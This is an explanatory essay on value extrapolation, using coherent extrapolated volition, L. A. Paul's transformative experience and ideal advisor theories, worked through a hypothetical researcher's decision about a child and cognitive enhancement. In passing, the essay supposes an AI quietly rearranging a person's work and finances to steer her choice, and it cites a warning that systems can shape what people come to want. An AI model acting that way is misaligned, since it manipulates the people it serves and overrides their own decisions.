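# Value extrapolation and choices that transform the chooser

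## What value extrapolation is and what makes a choice transformative

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection, starting from what the person is like now. People do this for one another all the time. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you expect that your friend would have asked for it after seeing the shelf. The article names as forerunners in moral philosophy the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which explain what is good for someone, roughly, by what a fully informed version of that person would advise. The best-known form in AI research is coherent extrapolated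 volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should first act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

The idea is harder to apply when a choice alters the chooser's values. Someone who has a child, joins a religion or enhances their own mind may end up caring about different things, and may judge the choice differently before and after making it. Extrapolation starts from what a person is like now, so the result depends heavily on whether it is done before or after the change. Philosophers have proposed incompatible ways to handle this. For some of these events, psychologists have measured how much people's values change.

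### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

The essay gives four explanations of what is wrong with giving Fred box A. He will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably look back and wish he had picked B, whereas picking B would have left him satisfied. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. And he would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact. All four explanations favour box B, so it makes no difference in Fred's case which one we prefer. They can favour different options when the choice changes the chooser, because a prediction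 that someone will look back satisfied is about the person the choice produces, while a claim that someone would have chosen differently with better information is about the person making the choice.

A friend who knows the diamond is in box B could advise Fred to ask for that box, open both boxes and let him look, or simply hand him box B. More drastically, the friend could destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into box A so that Fred's mistaken request gets him the diamond. The friend could also let him choose the wrong box, so that he takes more care over boxes in future. These options differ a good deal in how much they leave to Fred, but all rest on the same judgment about what he wants.

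Yudkowsky then considers a harder case. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question for his volition is what the code of a friendly AI should be. To answer it, Fred would need whole disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence, rather than just one missing fact. Even a successful crash course would take years, and he would write different AIs depending on how his life went. Yudkowsky leaves open whether today's Fred would recognise any of these future Freds, who have given up so many of his people's beliefs. But he points out that some of Fred's present wishes already apply. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

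Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the procedure that takes facts about Fred and produces a conclusion about his volition. Its inputs are what the AI knows of Fred's mind, possibly a complete readout of his brain state, and whatever else the AI knows, such as where the diamond is. He describes the next step only as "something complicated". He warns that naming a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates volition. A programmer could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads messages in the waving of its leaves. An extrapolation therefore needs some account of which imagined changes still yield an answer about Fred and which merely put something else in his place.

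### The clauses of CEV

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal to extrapolate everyone's values together. Yudkowsky stated it in short clauses, using what he called poetic terms, and explained each clause.

The clause "knew more" covers the diamond case. "Thought faster" concerns how a person uses what they already know. Suppose you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, you would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause also covers thinking better, as with more neurons or more computing power, provided that the change straightforwardly extends how the person already thinks.

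"Were more the people we wished we were" refers to people's wishes about their own character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. In the extrapolation, this hope grows stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Fred already wants the change that the extrapolation imagines.

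"Had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People form their wishes in company, and some of what makes them kinder comes from others, so the model has to include that company. Two linked clauses limit CEV to matters on which the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, CEV should keep the options open. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so coherence is not the same as a majority vote.

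The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the procedure counts only the desires and traits a person would want counted. It must therefore settle whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out what his desires together imply. A companion clause on interpretation allows the dynamic to rewrite itself or be replaced by something else. Yudkowsky accordingly called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first step for finding out what solution people want rather than the solution itself. If humanity's extrapolated wish were for no extrapolation at all, the system would replace itself or shut down.

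A later, plainer restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky edited with others, extrapolates a single person in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge along with somewhat more self-control. It also advises against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI, because CEV is too complicated to get right on the first attempt. Recent alignment research mostly treats CEV as a precursor. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, lists it among the early versions of "indirect normativity", the strategy of giving an AI a method for finding its goals instead of the goals themselves. The paper's own approach does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

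### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three measures to distinguish the ways an extrapolation can go wrong. He called the measures ad hoc and expected something more elegant to replace them.

Spread is the extent to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable or random. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. There is spread if the best possible prediction is a 30 per cent chance that you will want one, depending on things nobody can find out or compute.

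Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's wishes. For example, you might not want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but complain indignantly that you had wanted one if you didn't. Better prediction cannot fix this, because the wishes themselves conflict.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to your present self, and it also reflects how firm the steps leading to that wish were. At short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem massively obvious in hindsight. At long distance, your present self would find the wish blankly incomprehensible, rather than outrageous or annoying. The box example is at such a short distance that people just say Fred wants box B, without mentioning extrapolation. His repudiation of the murder is at medium distance, although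 Yudkowsky suspects that people would call it short if they were used to modifying their own minds. Distance also affects what a helper may do, because Yudkowsky set limits on acting beyond what a person would agree to.

### Transformative choices

The vocabulary for discussing choices that transform the chooser comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, in which you have a single chance to become one. All your friends have already done it. They say that they love it and would never go back, and that you have to be a vampire to know what it is like.

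*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) defines a transformative experience, in the strict sense, as one that transforms a person in two ways, epistemically and personally. The epistemic change is that the person learns what the experience is like, which they could not have found out without having it. The personal change is to a core preference, or to something else important in what the person cares about and how they define themselves. In this report, a transformative choice is one whose outcome transforms the chooser in both ways.

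The epistemic half rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul adds that before she leaves the room, she cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her. Even if somebody assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red.

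Many experiences transform people in this way without changing their values. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul gave the example of durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Eating it teaches you what it tastes like, but your life goes on as before. She contrasted this with a man who was born deaf, is at home in the Deaf community, and is considering a cochlear implant. He cannot know beforehand what hearing is like, and hearing may change how he lives and what matters to him.

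Paul's main real-life case is having a first child. It has to be the first, because an experience transforms someone epistemically only if that kind of experience is new to them. A prospective parent has never felt attachment to a child of their own, or the exhaustion and intense emotion that come with it. For many people, the experience also changes what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds adoption, religious conversion, war and bereavement as candidates, several of which people don't choose. In Paul's account, discovering what an experience is like leads to the new values, whereas the encyclopedia allows that the two changes may simply happen together.

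Fred differs from a prospective parent on both counts. Someone can tell him where the diamond is, and he wants diamonds as much after opening the box as before. Paul also argues that people cannot rationally make a transformative choice by imagining what the result will be like for them, but one can accept her definitions without accepting that conclusion.

### Mara's two decisions

Mara, a hypothetical researcher, has no children and has built her life around her research. She likes working late on problems nobody else has solved, and she guards her independence. She now has to decide whether to have a child and whether to take a cognitive enhancement, which is a lasting increase in the capacity to think, learn or remember that goes beyond treating an illness. We assume that the enhancement works and is permanent.

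Mara's present self is the Mara who is deciding, with the values she has today. A later self is Mara as she is after a change. If she has the child, her later self may rank the child above any result she could publish, and be glad she made the choice. This approval of the choice that produced her is called later endorsement. She may also regret the choice. Mara's idealised self, distinct from both, is an imagined Mara with full information and no errors of reasoning, who may never exist.

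Mara might approve of whichever option she took. As a mother she would be glad of her child, and without a child she would be glad of the years of research. This is close to the reverse of the banana muddle, in which the person complains either way, and it does not fit neatly under any of the three measures. Her approval need not be random, neither later Mara contradicts herself, and each could easily explain her satisfaction.

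The enhancement raises a separate difficulty, because thinking faster and better is one of the hypothetical improvements in CEV, and Mara would actually be making it to herself. The enhanced Mara might therefore seem to be an approximation of her idealised self, with more authority than an ordinary later self. Or the treatment might change her in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning better.

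### How researchers measure values

Whether events of this kind change people's values is partly an empirical question, and most of the relevant surveys use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. It arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so a taste for novelty is hard to combine with a love of old customs. In a common version of the survey, respondents read short portraits of people, such as someone to whom it is important to be rich, and answer "How much like you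 is this person?" on a six-step scale. Because some respondents rate nearly everything as important, researchers correct for each person's average answer, which leaves the relative importance of each value to that person. They can then measure mean-level change, which is a rise or fall in a group's average score on a value, and rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their positions relative to one another. Either can change without the other. If every new parent moved equally far towards security, the average would shift but the ranking would stay the same, and if half moved up and half moved down, the ranking would change but the average might not. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and measured all the values except tradition. The rank-order correlation, which would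 be 1 if nobody changed places, averaged 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 across the whole period. It was already about 0.53 after a single year, so much of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise in how people answer rather than real change in their values.

### Whose verdict, by what path, and for what use

A procedure that extrapolated Mara's values would have to settle whose judgement to use, because her present self, the later self she would become and her idealised self may give different answers about the child. The philosopher Daniel Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), describes the choice as one between past, present and transformed preferences, and notes that the chooser probably does not know the transformed ones. AI researchers have run into a similar problem. People's preferences range from passing wants to long-term commitments, and *Constructive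 Alignment* (2026) says it is unclear which layer an AI system should treat as authoritative. The Arbital article starts from present values. A pill that would make you want to kill people would not make killing right once you had swallowed it. Philosophers dispute, among other things, whether becoming a mother is anything like swallowing a pill.

How a person comes to approve of a choice also matters. Mara might come to approve of motherhood through years of looking after a child, or through a drug that made her content with whatever she had, and she could express her approval in the same words either way. Paul raises this worry about her vampires, whose enthusiasm may only show what the bite did to their desires. Extrapolation also needs a rule about which paths are acceptable, since an idealised Mara is the product of a series of imagined changes. Yudkowsky asked for these steps to be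 firm. Arbital separates valid arguments from things that merely change a person's mind, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that in effect hacks the brain. The problem is worse if the system doing the extrapolating also talks to Mara every day, because people partly form their preferences through such conversations. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences might succeed by shaping what people come to want.

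The verdict could be used to act for Mara or only to advise her, and the options resemble those for Fred. An AI that expected Mara to be glad of a child could tell her so and give its reasons. It could also rearrange her work and finances so that having a child became the easy option, which is closer to moving the diamond while Fred isn't looking. If Paul is right, nobody can offer Mara the gentlest remedy, the equivalent of opening the boxes and letting her see for herself. Accepting the verdict also doesn't settle how it may be used. Someone might think that Mara's idealised self knows best what she should do, and still think that others may do no more than tell her.

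## The view that a transformed life cannot be valued in advance

Paul holds that Mara cannot work out beforehand how good or bad having a child would be for her. If that is right, a procedure that extrapolates Mara's values faces a problem. It is supposed to determine what she would want with better information, but she can seemingly get the information she lacks only by living as a parent. Paul also argues that the values Mara would use to judge that life may change, which is a separate problem.

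### The argument from ignorance

Paul takes her standard of rationality from expected utility theory, the usual formal account of choice under uncertainty. For each option, you list the possible outcomes, put a value (a "utility") on each, multiply each value by the probability of that outcome, and add up the products. For an act A, the expected utility is the sum, over all the possible states of the world S, of p(S if A) × u(A and S). A rational person picks an act with the highest total. Paul does not demand precision, and rough values and probabilities will do. Her argument then runs as follows:

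1. To choose rationally between having a child and remaining childless, a person must be able to put at least an approximate value on each outcome.
2. When people make this choice in the usual way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it will be like for them. Paul calls this the outcome's subjective value.
3. Having a first child is a new kind of experience, and nobody can know what a new kind of experience is like without having it.
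4. So a person without children cannot put even an approximate value on having one.
5. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child in this way, and nobody can rationally choose against it in this way either.

The second step limits the argument to people who decide by imagining what parenthood would be like. Someone who wants an heir may have a reason that doesn't depend on this. Paul replies that the experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs such reasons. Someone who wants to pass on their DNA still has to weigh that against the possibility of years of misery.

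Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth steps. Paul thinks other people's descriptions cannot teach you what a new kind of experience is like. She borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who had never tasted the Australian spread Vegemite. Being told that it tastes rather like Marmite would have helped him only if he had tasted Marmite. Looking after a niece teaches you how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but in Paul's view it doesn't teach you what having your own child is like. Even if you guessed the right value by luck, the guess would still have been irrational.

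Decision theorists also have rules for people who cannot assign probabilities. The "maximin" rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and "maximax" picks the option with the best possible outcome. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to order the plain steak instead of the adventurous seafood, because she knows roughly what decent steak and bad seafood are like. But both rules need values for the outcomes, so they don't help someone choosing between marmalade and Vegemite who has never tasted Vegemite. Paul considers labelling the outcomes "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", but argues that the taster still wouldn't know how intense the delight or disgust would be.

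### The argument from changing values

Even if Mara could learn what motherhood would be like, she would still have to decide which values to judge it by. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. A woman who is thinking of adopting a child currently values time with friends more than time with family. Adopting would mean more time with family and less with friends, so by her present values it is the worse option. She will go on thinking so if she doesn't adopt, but if she does, she will come to value family time more and judge adoption to have been the better option. Under expected utility theory, she should use her utilities to decide, but she has one set now and may have the opposite set later.

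More information does not remove this difficulty. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) raises it for people who foresee that their preferences will change. The two arguments therefore raise different problems for value extrapolation. If Mara's problem is ignorance, a better-informed procedure might solve it. If she and her later self rank the options differently, even a procedure with complete information about both would need a reason to favor one ranking.

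### Being uncertain about one's own utilities

Pettigrew answers the argument from ignorance by treating Mara's own utilities as uncertain. She already divides the future into possible states of the world, and she can divide it more finely so that each state also specifies which utility function she turns out to have. The utility of an act in the state "S, and my utility function is u₁" is then the value that u₁ gives to that act in S. She doesn't need to know what motherhood is like to write down the possibilities, because utilities are only numbers. She does need probabilities for them, which she can get from evidence, including what parents report.

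Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, gives an example in which, of 100 parents, 70 rate the utility of being a parent at 12, 20 rate it at 2, and 10 rate it at −5. A person who uses these proportions as probabilities gets an expected utility of 0.7 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.3, and can compare that with the value of staying childless.

Paul objects that someone who chooses in this way is alienated from the decision. She wants people to choose from their own point of view, and here other people's reports seem to have replaced it. Pettigrew replies that Mara would be using the reports to learn about herself. If a survey showed that 70 per cent of parents valued parenthood highly, she might put her own chance of doing so at 70 per cent. But if she then learned that everybody in the survey had drastically different tastes from hers in everything else, she would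 abandon that figure. Someone who was merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to abandon it. Pettigrew seems right. People take up exercise because of statistics about strangers, and nobody thinks they have given up their own point of view on their health by doing so.

Villiger takes a more technical and more damaging objection from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a person whose utilities for three options are 1, 2 and 3 has the same preferences as someone whose utilities are 15, 25 and 35. When a parent reports a 12, Mara cannot tell what that would be on her own scale unless the two scales share at least two fixed points, and ordinary surveys don't provide any. Parents can still report that they prefer their present life to the one they gave up, since that comparison uses only one person's scale. But if most parents prefer parenthood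 and a minority do not, Mara also needs to know how much better it is for the majority and how much worse for the rest, and she can't learn that from their preferences alone.

### Choosing without the missing value

Mara might not need an exact value to choose rationally. She only has to know which option is best, and a range of possible values is sometimes enough for that. Paul herself accepts that you can rationally avoid being eaten by a shark without imagining what it is like. Villiger explains this by setting the utility of a neutral experience at zero. Every possible value of the shark attack is below zero, so staying on the beach is better whatever the attack's exact value. He would say the same about sticking a sharp tool into your thigh.

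Parenthood is a harder case because it might be good or bad. Villiger argues that even then people know something about how the possible outcomes are distributed, and he takes them to be skewed towards the negative. Combined with the known value of staying as you are, this is sometimes enough to decide the choice. He presents this as a new argument that both staying childfree and gender transition can be rational. Much therefore depends on how good a person's life already is. Mara likes hers, so the approach may favour keeping it, though mostly because so little is known about the alternative.

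Other philosophers try to do without subjective value altogether. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue that Paul's problem arises only for a "texture fetishist", somebody for whom the value of an outcome depends very heavily on the texture of experiencing it. Other people also care about their work, their partner and the good or harm they do, and they can often judge these in advance.

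Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, studied how much weight people give to what a transformative experience would be like. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, describes their main example. A woman bases 40 per cent of her decision on whether her partner wants a child, 35 per cent on money, and 25 per cent on what having a child would be like. Her partner wants a child, so having one scores 1 on that criterion and not having one scores 0. Money scores 0.5 either way. Having a child therefore leads by 0.575 to 0.175 before she considers the experience. Even if the experience turned out as badly as possible, childlessness would gain only 0.25 and still lose. When Reuter and Messerli asked people to weight six criteria for this decision, the subjective value of the experience received 17 per cent on average, and they calculated that it would change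 the decision in about 35 per cent of cases.

Villiger does not accept this result, because the scoring system limits how bad the experience can be. Without that limit, a miserable enough experience could outweigh the partner and the money together, which is Paul's point about swamping. He also cites a replication by Chituc and colleagues, which suggests that people give little weight to subjective value partly because they find it hard to evaluate, and might give it more if they could evaluate it. Villiger proposes that someone who wants a transformative outcome can rationally choose it on three conditions. New things she wanted in the past must have turned out well for her, others who wanted this outcome must report that it went well for them, and the option must be at least as good as the alternatives when the experience itself is left out. Parenthood meets the second condition only in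 part, since about 20 per cent of the 1,228 parents in a German survey he cites said they regretted becoming parents.

In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) disputes the link between knowing what an experience is like and knowing its value. If an experience has subjective value for you because you care about how it feels, you can know that value by knowing that you will like it and how much, without knowing the feeling itself. You may be unsure whether you will like it, but that is ordinary uncertainty, which expected utility theory was designed to handle. Paul could reply that the intensity of an experience adds to its value whether or not you like it. Bykvist finds this implausible and points out that even wine connoisseurs care more about a wine's balance than about the strength of its flavours.

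Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that similar experiences often give people partial knowledge of a transformative one, enough to estimate reasonably how desirable they would find it. Mara has loved people, lost sleep and been responsible for others, so Paul's comparison with a scientist who has never seen any colour seems too strong for her case. She has some relevant knowledge, though it may be too little for her to choose with confidence.

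### A predictor that models the later self

Yudkowsky's procedure might start from a complete readout of Mara's brain state and could try to calculate what she would be like after five years as a mother, so value extrapolation does not have to rely on her imagination.

Paul concedes in a footnote that the scientist in the black-and-white room might know which brain states red will cause in her, and arguably which beliefs and desires. Paul sets the possibility aside because ordinary people have no such knowledge. In another footnote, she doubts that even a perfect duplicate of you who had a child could convey to you what it is like. One can accept both remarks, because a good enough predictor could know how Mara would respond to motherhood without being able to give her the experience by describing it. On Bykvist's view, knowing how she would respond would be enough to value motherhood for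 her.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, is more pessimistic about AI. He considers a proposed system that would use a patient's emails, posts and other personal data to predict which treatment they would want if they could not decide for themselves. If Mara used such a system to decide whether to have a child, its data might include how often she watches baby videos, but this would be informative only on the assumption that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. Villiger sees a dilemma in which the prediction either concerns parenthood and draws on the values of people like Mara, or draws on Mara's own past and does not concern parenthood. He also considers a digital twin, a model trained on her data and then altered as though it had become a parent. Talking to it might make her later self less strange to her. But the twin would only imitate someone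 who had raised a child, and Villiger doubts that talking to it would help her more than talking to a parent who used to be very like her.

His dilemma is a fair criticism of systems that work from correlations, but it is less convincing against a detailed model of Mara's brain. An engineer uses tests of other steel to calculate how a new bridge will carry a load, and the result is still about the new bridge. A brain model would likewise use general facts about brains without assuming that Mara resembles the average mother. Nobody can build such a model today, and even a perfect one would be limited because, as Villiger mentions, how parenthood changes someone depends on the particular child. Nobody can know which child Mara would have, so the answer would contain some of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

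With a strong enough predictor, the argument from ignorance no longer shows that nobody could know the value of Mara's later life in advance. It becomes mainly a point about distance, in Yudkowsky's sense. The system might reach a correct verdict but be unable to explain it fully to present Mara, because part of the explanation is an experience she hasn't had. Paul would add that a choice made on the system's word would not be authentically Mara's. According to Villiger's survey, Paul would hold this even if Mara miraculously knew the right value without imagining the outcome, though Paul makes an exception where science is very accurate, as with the long-term harm of taking heroin. This worry is about how Mara ought to decide, and does not make the prediction less accurate.

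The argument from changing values holds even if the system predicts perfectly. Suppose Mara now ranks her research life above motherhood, would continue to do so without a child, and would reverse that ranking as a mother. Even a system that had all of this right, with nothing left to find out, could not determine which option she should take. Villiger reaches the same conclusion about AI advice, arguing that even if a system foresaw both the outcomes and the shift in values, how much weight to give present and future preferences would remain a normative question. Isaacs answers that standard decision theory uses only current preferences. That would settle Mara's case, but only by adopting a rule about whose preferences count, and no prediction could supply that rule. Mara could also ask which values she would like to have, but Pettigrew points out that this answer may change too, since she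 might now want to be someone who puts research first and later want to be someone who puts family first.

The argument applies only where Mara's present values differ from those she would have as a mother. If she already wanted a child, and the system correctly predicted that she would be glad to have one, there would be no disagreement to settle. Where the values do differ, the problem affects the extrapolation itself as well as the final comparison. If, as Paul holds, discovering what parenthood is like changes a parent's values, the procedure may be unable to model a Mara who "knew more" about motherhood and still had her present values.

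### How well people foresee parenthood and their own change

Paul's third and fourth steps imply that people's expectations of parenthood should be a poor guide to it. *Transition to Parenthood* (Tran, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this with a German survey that has interviewed the same people every year since 2008. The researchers selected 6,850 respondents who had no children at the start and followed them for up to eleven waves, during which 1,196 became parents. The survey had asked how strongly people expected rewards from children, such as staying young longer, and costs, such as being able to afford less. For those who became parents, the researchers used the latest answers given at least two years before the birth.

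Expectations predicted who would have a child. The odds of becoming a parent were 23 per cent lower for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of higher expected cost, and 20 to 23 per cent higher for each standard deviation of higher expected reward. Expectations also predicted how parents felt, but only weakly. In the year of the birth, parents who had expected costs one standard deviation higher were 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations less satisfied with their family life and took 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations less pleasure in parenting. Higher expected rewards went with about 0.1 standard deviations more pleasure and, less reliably, slightly more satisfaction. On their own, the two expectations accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences between parents on either measure.

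Even that may overstate how much people foresaw. At the first survey, when none of the respondents had children, those who expected greater drawbacks from parenthood were already less satisfied with their families, by a similar amount. Some of the link remained after the researchers adjusted for this earlier satisfaction. But family satisfaction averaged 0.30 standard deviations higher after the birth than in the two years before it, despite declining gradually over the years, and this gain was about the same whatever people had expected. Someone deciding whether to have a child mainly wants to know what difference the child will make, and people's expectations did not detectably help predict that. However, the study could have missed small effects, and people who dreaded parenthood were less likely to have children, so many of the most pessimistic forecasts went untested.

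These findings fit Paul's view of what individuals can foresee, but they also give some support to Pettigrew, because Mara could learn about an average gain from other people. Villiger's survey also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes at least as accurately as their feelings about familiar ones. If so, the errors come from how people forecast feelings in general, and the newness of the experience adds little to them.

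The best-known study of whether people foresee changes in their values is *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. People of all ages reported a good deal of past change and predicted much less to come. In one experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

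The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked the personality results against a survey that had tested the same Americans about a decade apart, and the reports of past change were closer to the measured change than the predictions were. That check did not cover values. Also, someone who thinks tradition is as likely to become more important to them as less important should give today's score as their best guess for ten years from now, even if they are sure the score will change. If researchers compare that guess with the size of the actual change, a sensible forecaster will seem to have underestimated it.

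*Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (2022), a later study by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, found a larger gap between past and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese. The Americans also tended to see their past selves as more different from their present selves than the Japanese did. Some of the apparent failure to predict change may therefore come from misremembering the past. If Mara told an extrapolating system that she would always put her research first, the system would have reason to doubt her forecast, but it could not correct it simply by asking older people how much they had changed.

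## The view that the fully informed self should decide

If Mara's present self and her later self would rank the options differently, one response is to let neither decide, because neither knows both lives. Mara has never been a parent, and if she has a child, she will never find out how her life would have gone without one. According to ideal advisor theories, what is good for Mara is whatever her idealised self, who knows both lives, would want for her.

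### From wanting to advising

On the simplest desire-based view of a person's good, something is good for you if you want it. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People also fail to want things that would be good for them, as when someone who would love pineapple has no wish to try it. In both cases, what the person would want if they knew more seems a better guide to their good than what they want now.

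Philosophers have worked on this idea since the nineteenth century. Henry Sidgwick identified a person's good with what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The emotional part matters for Mara, who could know every statistic about tired parents and still have little sense of how that tiredness feels. In 1979, Richard Brandt gave authority to the desires that survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. In 1986, Peter Railton defined a person's good as what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning, including errors about the means to his ends.

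Railton's wording makes the idealised self an advisor, and Yonatan Shemmer's *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) explains why this is an improvement. To have well-grounded desires about every life open to you, you would need to understand a great deal and perhaps to have lived those lives, which would make you a very different person. Suppose an uneducated labourer's informed counterpart has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The counterpart would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but this hardly shows that the labourer should. So Railton asks what the counterpart would want the labourer to want. Similarly, a fully informed Mara would have no use for a month of looking after a friend's baby, since she would learn nothing from it, but she might strongly recommend it to present Mara.

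The theory's main attraction is that it lets Mara be wrong about her own good without making anyone else the authority on it. If a relative tells her that a life without children is empty whatever she thinks, she can ask what the relative's opinion has to do with her. She would find it harder to dismiss the same verdict from someone who started with her desires and knows everything she doesn't. Sobel points out that parents appeal to something similar when they tell a child "try it, you might like it". The theory also seems to answer Paul's argument from ignorance, because the advisor would know what motherhood is like.

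### How the advisor would learn about every life

That promise depends on the advisor having some way to acquire the knowledge. Fifteen years before he defended informed desires, Sobel concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach was unworkable, largely because he could find no such way.

The advisor might learn by reading complete descriptions of Mara's life as a mother and her life without children. Sobel objects that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and Paul holds a similar view about parenthood.

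Perhaps the advisor has to live the lives one after another, but then the memory of one life affects the next, whatever the order. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Someone who has already had several kisses cannot experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would. An advisor who had raised Mara's child and then lived her childless life might spend it missing the child, which the real childless Mara would never do. In the other order, the advisor would come to motherhood after a full research career, and might give up her late nights more cheerfully than Mara would.

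In Sobel's remaining method, amnesia, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. This keeps her memories of one life from affecting how she experiences another, but she has to judge the lives afterwards, when she remembers all of them at once. Suddenly remembering a life alongside all the others may be very different from living it. Sobel adds that the process might drive the advisor insane, and that a version of Mara who could stay sane through it might be too different from Mara to serve as a standard for Mara's good.

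The worry about insanity is the least troubling, since it applies only to an advisor with something like a human mind. The difficulty about recollection is more serious, because it remains even if the restored memories are perfect. The advisor remembers loving a child more than anything else, and she also remembers decades in which she hardly thought about children. Her memories don't determine which of these attitudes she should use to compare the two lives, so the argument from changing values applies to her too.

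Sobel also raises two objections to the advice itself. An advisor's outlook would change over time, so Mara has a series of idealised selves, one for each moment, and they may disagree. And an advisor used to a perfect mind might look at Mara's ordinary life as we would look at our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. A milder form of this bias would matter for Mara's other decision, because an advisor far cleverer than she is may think poorly of her unenhanced life by contrast with its own.

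### Whether the advisor speaks for Mara

Even an advisor who had somehow learned about every life might have changed too much by doing so. The philosopher Connie Rosati made this objection in 1995, based on the principle that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In a review of her paper, Kurt Norlin (1995) illustrates it with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor needs a capacity for empathy that she lacks. The advisor may then urge her to be more tactful, but she may not care. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would like it.

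Mara could respond to her own advisor in the same way. To appreciate motherhood fully, the advisor must be able to feel an attachment to a child that Mara has never felt. If the advisor then recommends having a child, Mara might say that somebody who already loves children has taken her place.

Rosati did not think this settled the matter. As Shemmer reports, she allowed that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made us seek advice. Mara has such a concern, since she wonders whether her independence is worth what she would give up for it, and someone who knew both lives could help her answer that. But Rosati also warned that full information would change a personality in so many ways that objectionable traits might appear along with the useful ones.

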